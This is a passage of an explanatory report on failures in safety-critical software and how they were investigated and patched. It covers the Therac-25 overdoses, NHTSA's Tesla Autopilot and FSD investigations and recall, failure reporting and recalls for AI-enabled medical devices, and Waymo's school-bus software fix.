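AECL was in the best position to connect the accidents, but FDA investigators found that it had no procedure for following up suspected accidents. US rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries, and the FDA did not learn of the Kennestone accident until after the ones at Tyler. Other hospitals learned most of what they knew about the accidents from one another.

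The machine also kept few records. Its treatment printout was off at Kennestone, and the computer had too little memory for a detailed log. Without one, engineers could not tell whether a switch had sent the wrong signal, the software had given the wrong command or a motor had briefly malfunctioned. Leveson and Turner point out that investigators can always blame a software error on a temporary hardware failure. At Hamilton, AECL blamed a temporary switch failure, though it had found nothing wrong with the switch.

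The error messages gave operators no reason to suspect an overdose. An AECL technician testified that Malfunction 54 meant a dose that was either too high or too low, but the operator's manual did not explain it. A therapist at another clinic reported that on some days the machine had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions, all attributed to underdoses. Operators had learned from experience that these interruptions were harmless.

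Leveson notes that the software worked tens of thousands of times before a patient received an overdose, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety. The company had already found a problem with the cursor-up key at two clinics in 1985, and both times believed it had fixed the software. Nobody knows whether that problem was related to the Tyler accidents.

### What the final plan added

AECL submitted its first corrective plan in June 1986. The FDA kept asking for missing details and tests, and the two were still negotiating when the sixth overdose happened. An AECL manager said the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented it, but nobody had installed them yet. In February 1987, US and Canadian regulators had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment.

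The final plan, that July, corrected both known faults. It also added protection against faults that nobody had found:

- A hardware circuit would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software.
- A separate sensor would show the turntable's position, and interlocks would block the beam if the turntable was in the field-light position or between positions.
- Any interruption involving the dose would end the treatment, and the operator would have to enter the whole prescription again.
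- Plain error messages would replace the cryptic codes.

A consultant who inspected the software found no errors in the parts that spread the beam and selected its energy, but the code was too complex to give much confidence. AECL therefore planned hardware interlocks for those functions as well. Miller wrote that the FDA could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new safeguards would prevent catastrophic results.

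Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing individual software faults does not make a system safe, because there will always be another. One could fairly reply that AECL ignored or barely investigated reports, so deploy-and-patch never had a proper trial. But even a diligent company would probably have needed separate accidents to discover two such different faults, unless something stopped the beam before it hurt anyone.

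The older Therac-20 had that protection. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, fuses had blown as often as three times a week whenever a new class arrived, ever since the university acquired the machine. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, the physicist Frank Borger traced the blown fuses to the same timing fault. Students had triggered it repeatedly without hurting anyone because the machine's circuits kept the beam off. Nobody recognised the blown fuses as a warning until two patients in Texas had died.

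## Tesla Autopilot and crashes shared between driver and software

Crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, are hard to trace to one cause because a person is supposed to be supervising the software. If the car hits a parked fire engine while the driver is looking at a phone, both the software and the driver failed to react. Fritz Hager could track down the Therac-25's timing fault more easily because it appeared whenever someone typed fast enough.

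Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also steers on city streets, but it is still Level 2 and requires the same supervision.

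### Driver, software or design

An investigator could blame the fire-engine crash on the driver, the software, or the design of how they work together. That design includes the warnings, the checks on driver attention, and the rules about where the system will switch on. All three can be causes at once, because a change in any one of them might have prevented the crash.

The repair depends on how engineers explain the crash. If they blame the software, they will improve its detection of parked vehicles. If they blame the design, they might make the warnings harder to ignore or stop Autopilot from working on certain roads. If they blame the driver, they have nothing to patch, and the crash doesn't count against the system. Developers therefore have an interest in blaming drivers, though drivers are sometimes at fault.

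Improving only the software can make crashes more common. When a car handles routine driving smoothly, drivers can become less vigilant, which researchers call automation complacency (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026). Suppose the software misses a hazard once every 10,000 miles, and the driver fails to step in one time in 100. The car then crashes once every million miles. Now suppose a patch reduces the misses to one every 50,000 miles, but drivers trust the software more and fail to step in one time in ten. The car then crashes once every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before.

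### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into eleven incidents involving parked emergency vehicles and Teslas on Autopilot. In June 2022, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. By then it was also examining whether Autopilot was undermining drivers' supervision, according to NHTSA's *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*.

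The agency closed the analysis in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), its staff studied video, data recorders and logs in depth for 446 crashes up to August 2022. For the other 510, they relied mainly on the accounts Tesla had filed under the federal crash-reporting order, plus videos and logs for some.

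| How NHTSA sorted the crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver cancelled Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little data to decide | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
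| The car was using a test version of FSD | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its findings on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. If all 131 crashes that it couldn't classify belonged in those rows, the total would be more than a quarter higher.

In the collisions with something ahead, many drivers had plenty of time to react. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19. A car at 70 mph covers about 500 feet in five seconds. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either never braked or braked less than a second before impact. In July 2023, for instance, a Tesla on a highway in Warrenton, Virginia, struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. The crash was fatal, and NHTSA concluded that an attentive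 driver would have seen the truck in time.

The accidental cancellations are a clearer example of a design problem. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed and began to drift while the driver may have believed it was still steering, a mistake engineers call mode confusion. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in depth, the driver had overridden the steering less than five seconds before the crash.

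These figures leave out every occasion when a driver noticed a hazard and braked, so they can't show how often supervision fails. Inattentive drivers also crash without assistance, and the crash analysis doesn't show how many of these collisions would have happened anyway.

NHTSA had other evidence that the design was at fault. The drivers in the crashes had passed Tesla's attention checks, so the checks were evidently accepting drivers who weren't paying enough attention. The agency also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, while the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and resumed afterwards. NHTSA thought Autopilot's response could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It also objected to the name Autopilot,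 which suggests that the driver is not in control.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concluded that Autopilot had weak checks on the driver, but was easy to switch on and encouraged drivers to trust it. This combination created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. NHTSA called the misuse foreseeable, so Tesla could not dismiss the problem by pointing out that drivers had ignored their instructions.

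### The crashes Tesla doesn't hear about

Privately owned Teslas send crash data to the company over the mobile network if the car has a signal and the crash hasn't damaged its antenna. Tesla usually receives these data only when the crash triggers an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or the part of the bonnet that protects pedestrians. NHTSA estimates that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. It also found Autopilot crashes, some of them severe, that Tesla's cars had not sent data about.

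Tesla uses the same connections to count its fleet's miles, and that count doesn't depend on an airbag going off. Unrecorded crashes therefore make the failure rate look too low. If Tesla knew about all its miles but only half its crashes, it would calculate half the true rate.

Comparing crash counts between carmakers can make Tesla look worse than it should, because most of the companies that NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customers to report crashes and may miss even more of them than Tesla does. So NHTSA looked at how the crashes had happened rather than relying on a simple comparison of counts.

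### Tesla's safety comparisons

Tesla publishes crash rates for driving with and without Autopilot and has long presented them as evidence that Autopilot makes driving safer. According to NHTSA, Tesla usually states these rates as miles driven per deployment of an airbag or similar device.

The definition of a crash can distort such a comparison. If airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes, an average car goes more than five times as far between airbag crashes as between police-reported ones. Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with a national count of all police-reported crashes would therefore make Teslas look that much safer even if they were only average.

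Road type also affects the comparison. Tesla intends Autosteer mainly for motorways with controlled access, which have fewer crashes per mile than ordinary streets. Suppose that drivers have an airbag crash once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every million miles elsewhere, and that Autopilot makes no difference. If 90% of the miles driven with Autopilot are on motorways, compared with 30% of the miles driven without it, cars using Autopilot would average 3.1 million miles between crashes and the others 1.3 million, so Autopilot would look more than twice as safe.

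Teslas are also newer than the average American car, and newer cars tend to have better brakes and automatic emergency braking. Tesla's separate figure for its own cars without Autopilot is a reasonable answer to that criticism, since it compares Teslas with Teslas and can use the same definition of a crash for both. But it doesn't account for road type. Drivers may also switch Autopilot off when traffic or weather gets difficult, so the hardest miles would count as driving without Autopilot.

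A fair comparison would match the roads, the weather and the drivers, but it would still measure how safely people drive *with* Autopilot. A good result would be a reason to keep using the system under supervision. It would be weak evidence that anyone could rely on the software alone, because drivers may have kept many of its failures from becoming crashes.

### The recall of December 2023

After two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023, nearly every Tesla it had built for the US market. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) states that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", which acknowledges a design weakness but still describes the driver's behaviour as misuse. The report gives no cause for the defect and adds that Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the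 investigation.

Owners did not have to visit a garage, because Tesla sent the remedy, recall 23V-838, as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

| Problem | What the update changed |
|---|---|
| Drivers may not realise that Autosteer is off | An optional setting lets them start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, and turning the wheel then switches off the cruise control as well |
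| Drivers can use Autopilot away from motorways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers may stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | More monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers may stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after repeated forced shutdowns |
| Drivers may not notice the warnings | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

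The first change was a sensible fix for mode confusion. When the cruise control switches off along with the steering, the car slows noticeably, which alerts the driver to take over. But Tesla left the new setting off on cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu and turn it on, which they were unlikely to do if they didn't know about the problem. NHTSA's testers also found that they could change the setting again while driving.

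Tesla also largely left drivers to decide where to use Autopilot. The update made Autopilot stricter away from motorways, but didn't confine it to the roads Tesla had designed it for.

### Did the update work?

NHTSA opened recall query RQ24-009 on the day it closed EA22-002, to find out whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cited 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, and all three of the original problems were still occurring. In nine crashes the Tesla hit something ahead of it, in six it lost grip, and in five the driver had apparently cancelled Autosteer by accident.

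This shows that the update had not eliminated the problems, but not whether it had reduced them. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three kinds in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 17 a month. The 20 later crashes occurred over at most four and a half months, which is fewer than five a month. The lower rate could be due only to missing reports, since the later count was preliminary, or to fewer cars having the update, since many didn't have it for the whole period.

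NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage on Autopilot, separately for cars with and without the update, which would let the agency compare the two groups' crash rates in the same weeks and similar weather. It also asked how many drivers had switched on the one-pull setting, and whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent.

Other evidence made the agency doubtful. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began between updated and older cars. Tesla had also revised one of the five changes after releasing it, adjusting how sensitively Autopilot checked for attention just after the driver switched it on. Crashes after the recall therefore may not all involve the same version of the remedy.

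Tesla had released two other updates outside the recall, one to reduce skidding on wet roads and the other to reduce high-speed crashes in turn-only lanes. Both addressed problems that NHTSA had raised before the recall, and the agency asked why Tesla had left the updates out of it. Continuing to fix problems is good engineering, but a regulator checking one remedy needs to know about the others, because a fall in skidding crashes might have come from an update outside the recall.

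Tesla was due to answer by 1 July 2024, but NHTSA (2024) extended the deadline for the remaining answers to 28 August. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion since. By January 2026, however, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

### Investigations that ended well for Tesla

NHTSA has also closed two other Tesla investigations in 2026. One concerned Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners move their cars through car parks by phone. Cars had bumped into garage doors, gates and parked vehicles, usually at low speed and without injuring anyone. Tesla responded with several updates that made the cars better at detecting obstacles and recognising when a camera was blocked. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature after software fixes* reports that NHTSA closed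 the case in April, citing the fixes and how rare and minor the incidents were. The agency added that closing the case did not mean it had found the feature free of defects.

Deploy-and-patch suits this kind of problem because a dented garage door costs little to repair and it is usually obvious what the car hit. In July, the agency closed its other investigation, into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, because it had seen little evidence of a hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

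### Full Self-Driving under investigation

The investigations into FSD concern more serious failures. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded one of them to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency is examining whether the software detects when glare, dust or other conditions degrade the cameras' view, and whether it warns the driver properly. Digital Trends, citing Reuters, reports that the upgrade followed nine crashes, one of them fatal.

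Another investigation, opened in October 2025, covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using FSD. More than a dozen led to crashes or fires, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top auto regulator opens special probe after a Tesla slams into a Texas home* (2026). NHTSA is also looking into why Tesla apparently didn't report crashes as promptly as the law requires.

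Tesla has begun running robotaxis, which have no supervising driver to share the blame. In October 2026, NHTSA began considering a petition about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones, but this is not yet a formal investigation, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026).

### The Texas house crash of June 2026

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the authorities that the car had been on Autopilot, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Katy Tesla crash* (2026). Within days, Phil and Junko's *Weekly News*, a newsletter on automated vehicle safety, listed it as another fatal Tesla crash but described Autopilot's role as alleged.

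In July the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reported in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) that the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going faster than 70 mph when it crashed. This matched what Tesla had already said publicly. The Associated Press (2026) took the finding to suggest that the software was not to blame.

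The NTSB's report is preliminary and doesn't determine the probable cause. Covering Katy News' *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash* adds that NHTSA is also investigating and that prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter. The victim's family is suing him and Tesla, claiming that the system failed to recognise the end of the street or that the car accelerated by itself. In March, NHTSA had rejected a petition to recall 2.26 million Teslas over unintended acceleration after finding no evidence of a defect.

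Investigators have not confirmed the allegation that Autopilot or FSD contributed to this crash. If the driver deliberately floored the accelerator, most people would hold him responsible. But *Tesla Lawsuit Filed Over Death of Martha Avila* reports that he allegedly passed out, and that the pedal was fully down six seconds before the crash. This raises the design question of whether a car with driver assistance should accept full acceleration for six seconds on a street with a 30 mph limit. Drivers have to be able to override the software, sometimes urgently, so restricting acceleration could also cause crashes.

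On 13 October 2026, another Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed his account when Digital Trends reported it, but the car's logs could show what the system was doing. If his account is correct, the software missed the cones, flares and emergency lights, and its driver monitoring failed to detect that he was asleep.

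## Failure reports on AI-enabled medical devices

When a patient comes to harm while a doctor is using AI software, the cause could be the software, the doctor or the illness itself. Identifying the cause is therefore at least as hard as in a Tesla crash, and the public reports contain much less detail than a car's logs.

Those reports matter because most AI-enabled devices reach US hospitals with little testing on patients. The FDA lists 1,357 such devices, 78% of them in radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Nearly all came through 510(k) clearance, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but not that patients do better with it. Doctors and regulators therefore learn much of what they know about a device after its release.

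### How a failure gets into MAUDE

The FDA collects reports of device failures in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*), a manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The rule covers some near misses, unlike the US crash-reporting order. The manufacturer must evaluate the cause of each event and try to obtain any missing information.

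A malfunction is a device's failure to meet its specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The specifications include every claim on the label, according to UTMB's *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition*, a policy page from a Texas medical university.

Hospitals must report device-related deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer. At the time of the Therac-25 accidents, only manufacturers had to report them. But hospitals still don't have to report malfunctions that injured nobody, and all reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients.

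A manufacturer must file a report if its device may have contributed to harm, so filing one neither proves nor admits that the device caused it. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is, because many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and nobody records how often people use each device. The agency therefore advises against using the reports to compare devices or to judge whether a device's failure rate has changed, which is what someone evaluating a patch would want to know.

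Manufacturers also file reports late and with errors. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study of 6,308 summary reports, each of which can cover many events, for medical devices of all kinds. The study found that 55% of the reports missed the 30-day deadline and that errors on the form left 11,902 events out of the count. Most of the events involved devices in the highest-risk class, which includes very few AI-enabled devices, so the error rates for AI may differ.

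### What 943 reports contained

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic assessment of MAUDE reports on AI-enabled devices. It covers 823 devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023, and 943 reports from the same years.

Two products accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One was a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes in patient samples, with 319 reports, mostly of wrong identifications. The other was DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, with 275, mostly of incorrect readings. Babic and colleagues caution that these products may not be worse than others, because their manufacturers may just be more diligent about reporting. They also state that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but this doesn't fit their breakdown, in which the four largest product categories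 make up 82%.

The reports consisted of 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Neither death appears to have been related to the device. In one of the injury cases, a heart test had wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent care, and the company traced the error to a human analyst. The number of reports is evidently a poor guide to how dangerous a device is. A system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, both filed as malfunctions, but in each case it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

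Many reports also lacked basic facts, more often than reports on medical devices in general.

| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | Medical devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The missing locations are a particular problem for AI, because software that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

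### Errors that no single patient reveals

Babic and colleagues show that some AI failures are visible only across a large group of patients, while MAUDE collects reports one patient at a time. In their example, software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. That should happen one time in five, so the doctor has nothing to report. But if the software gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 of them have the disease, it is badly wrong, even though each of the 70 healthy patients looks like an ordinary miss.

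A change in the patient population causes the same difficulty. A hospital might start using software on older patients than those in its training data, an example of covariate shift. There might also be concept drift, where the link between the measurements and the disease changes, for instance because a new treatment alters what a blood test result means. In both cases the software can become less accurate without any identifiable malfunction. It can also perform well on average while failing one ethnic or age group.

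Errors that a doctor accepts can also easily go unreported. If the software marks a scan as clear and the radiologist agrees, a tumour found a year later may look like the radiologist's oversight. Babic and colleagues found that MAUDE has no way to track how users' mistakes relate to the software's output. They also point out that doctors may ignore a tool they find useless, and a useless tool is not ordinarily reportable.

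One proposal is for manufacturers to report every quarter on significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use, and to check whether similar patients get similar results. This would catch problems that individual reports miss, provided the manufacturer notices when its customers begin using the device differently.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The most detailed recall study is *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* by Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026). They followed 903 devices from FDA authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024, and searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for problems with each device. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices (4.8%), half of them within about 15 months.

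Of the devices without a clinical performance study, 7.8% had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrank after adjustment for other differences. A typical device with no reported problems had an estimated 4.9% chance of a recall in the first year if it lacked a clinical study and 3.7% if it had one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. Recall rates differed more clearly between devices with and without hardware. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of standalone software, so the AI may not have been at fault in many of these recalls.

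Only 14 of the 43 recalled devices had a matching report in MAUDE. The search relied on device and manufacturer names, so it may have missed some reports. Even so, manufacturers probably found many of the faults in other ways, perhaps through their own tests or customers' calls. Their ability to find faults is encouraging, but an outsider watching MAUDE would often have had no warning.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. More than half of the recalls were still unresolved when the study ended. The researchers could not include software updates that manufacturers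 had not labelled as recalls, so a company that patches its software without declaring a recall would have a better record than one that labels every fix as a recall.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers clearances up to July 2023, found adverse event reports for 5.2% of AI-enabled devices and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates were lower than those for other 510(k) devices. That could mean AI-enabled devices are safer, or that their errors are harder to notice.

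### The TruDi surgical navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the software. The new features identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

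The device had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* reported that the agency had since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. In most of these cases, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two other patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

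Both stroke patients are suing in Texas. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" connecting the system or its AI to any injury. Integra LifeSciences (2026) was still promoting TruDi to surgeons that October.

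### Why the rise in reports does not settle the question

Reports rose about ninefold, from eight in three years (fewer than three a year) to 100 in about four years (about 25 a year). But Reuters did not have the number of operations, so the failure rate is unknown.

If surgeons had used TruDi in 2,000 operations a year before the AI features were added and 20,000 a year afterwards, the rate of reports would have fallen slightly, from 1.3 to 1.25 per 1,000 operations. If use had only doubled, to 4,000 operations a year, the rate would have risen to 6.3 per 1,000, almost five times the earlier rate. The public figures are compatible with either case.

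Reporting habits could have changed as well. Doctors may be quicker to report a problem if they know the device contains AI or have read about a lawsuit. A new owner may apply different standards for what to report. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of the same incident. But if surgeons blamed their own technique for some of the injuries, the reports would understate the problem.

Even a higher rate would not show that the AI was responsible. Surgeons might have started using TruDi for more difficult operations, or other parts of the software might have changed in the same update. Some surgeons may not have been using the AI features when the injuries happened.

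To separate these explanations, investigators would need the number of operations for each software version, a record of which features were in use, and the outcome of every operation, whether or not anyone filed a report. They could then compare operations with and without the AI features at the same hospitals over the same period, adjusting for how difficult each surgery was. Injury rates for other navigation systems would also help show how often these injuries happen anyway.

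Such a comparison would require many operations. If serious injuries occurred in one in 2,000 operations without the AI features and one in 1,000 with them, investigators would need about 47,000 operations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring how far an instrument's displayed position was from its true position would be much quicker, because every operation measured would provide data, including those in which the surgeon noticed the error and nobody was hurt.

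A manufacturer with access to the details can reach a different conclusion from the person who reported a failure. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event. It blamed some of the others on the way the data were displayed, but declined to explain every case fully, so outsiders can't check how many of the 16 were failures of the AI.

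### Approving software changes in advance

Manufacturers can improve AI software by retraining it on new data, but a new FDA submission for every significant change would slow them down. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* explains that in 2024 the agency issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer specify updates in advance and make them later without a new submission. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.

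A plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, the manufacturer might plan to retrain it on scans from additional hospitals. The plan would specify how engineers will choose the new scans, which separate scans they will use for testing, and what detection rate the updated software must reach. It would also assess the risk that catching smaller bleeds will mean more false alarms.

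Suitable changes include making the software more accurate at its existing task and letting it accept images from more types of scanner. A plan can sometimes extend the software to a specified group of patients. Every update has to stay within the device's intended use, so a plan can't turn a device that detects bleeding into one that diagnoses tumours.

These plans address one weakness of deploy-and-patch well. The manufacturer commits to tests and pass marks before it writes the update, so it can't choose an easier test afterwards. This makes a regression less likely to reach patients.

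Planned updates work less well against errors nobody has noticed. A manufacturer can't plan a specific repair for an unknown fault, and its tests can miss a fault that an update introduces. Suppose the test set for the brain-scan software contains 1,000 scans with bleeding, 20 of them from patients who have had brain surgery. If the old version missed two of those 20 and the updated version misses six, the overall detection rate falls by only 0.4 percentage points. A small improvement on the other 980 scans would offset that drop, and the update could pass.

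More frequent updates also make failure reports harder to interpret, because the FDA's list of MAUDE fields includes model, catalogue and lot numbers but no separate field for software version.

### FDA monitoring in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life cycle. In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform for adverse event reports that was due to replace the MAUDE database in May and publish device reports in real time. The Capitol Forum published its *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) in August, so MAUDE was still receiving data after May. Faster publication could help people spot clusters of similar failures sooner. But the FDA's announcement of the new system described no plan to collect figures on how often people use each device, so the reports still couldn't be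 used to calculate a failure rate.

About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the FDA's main technical unit for AI devices were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025, according to Reuters. Their work included trying to break the software and checking whether its performance deteriorated over time, which could be missed in individual failure reports. Two former employees said the workload had nearly doubled for some reviewers. The health department replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other device and is still recruiting specialists.

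## Waymo's school bus fix and the violations that followed

In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis kept driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo had installed a fix on every affected car by 17 November, but the violations continued, and a year later NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked. Outsiders can follow this case more easily than most medical device failures, because Waymo gave NHTSA the dates of the faulty release and the repair, and cameras on the buses recorded what the cars did.

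### How an update made the cars drive on

When children are getting on or off, a US school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers have to stop and wait until the bus driver turns the signals off. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the cars' failure to wait to a software release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The fault worked like this:

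1. The car stopped for the bus, or slowed down to stop.
2. The software predicted what the vehicles around it intended to do. The August release had changed how it made these predictions.
3. Using the new predictions, the software sometimes concluded that the car was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, such as a public bus.
4. Under an older rule, the car was supposed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, so it drove on while the bus still had its signals out.

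The older rule makes sense, since a robotaxi that blocks a bus delays everyone on board. It had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour, and became dangerous when the release changed the predictions it depended on. Engineers who checked only whether the new predictions were more accurate on average could easily have missed the problem. Like Cruise after its collision with the articulated bus, Waymo was repairing a fault it had recently introduced.

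The repair changed the car's priorities. A patched car was supposed to stay stopped for a school bus even if it seemed to be in another vehicle's way. This is more reliable than correcting the predictions alone, because the car should wait even when a prediction is wrong. But it only helps if the car detects that the bus's signals are on.

### From the first event to the recall

The first event Waymo attributes to this fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring and only later connected it to the August release.

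NHTSA learned of the problem from a news report about an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. A Waymo stopped on a side street next to a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing close to children who were getting off. This may or may not be the event in Waymo's report, which doesn't name the city and describes a car that slowed rather than stopped. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October, reasoning that a fleet driving 2 million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

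Waymo's engineers were already looking into a rise in how often the cars passed school buses, and they found the fault that month. On 30 October, a company safety committee approved a hotfix, a correction released ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo tested it, then installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. The process took eight weeks from the first known event, compared with two days for Cruise's bus patch.

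On 20 November, the Austin Independent School District demanded that Waymo stop driving while school buses were out, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, Topka (2025), asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would comply, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall.

Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company announced the recall three days later but refused to suspend service around schools because it believed the fix was good enough. The formal recall on 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

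Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Another Waymo had passed a stopped bus in Austin on 1 December, two weeks after the last car got the update. The bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, the district's police chief said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

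### How many violations came after the fix

Some news reports give the wrong number of violations after the fix. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, writes that Austin reported 19 after the update. The number comes from Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), where 19 is the total since the school year began in August. Five of the 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district that updates were in place.

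Even those five don't show that the patch failed, because 5 November was only the first day of the rollout and some of the cars involved may still have had the old software. If they did, Waymo's reassurance was premature.

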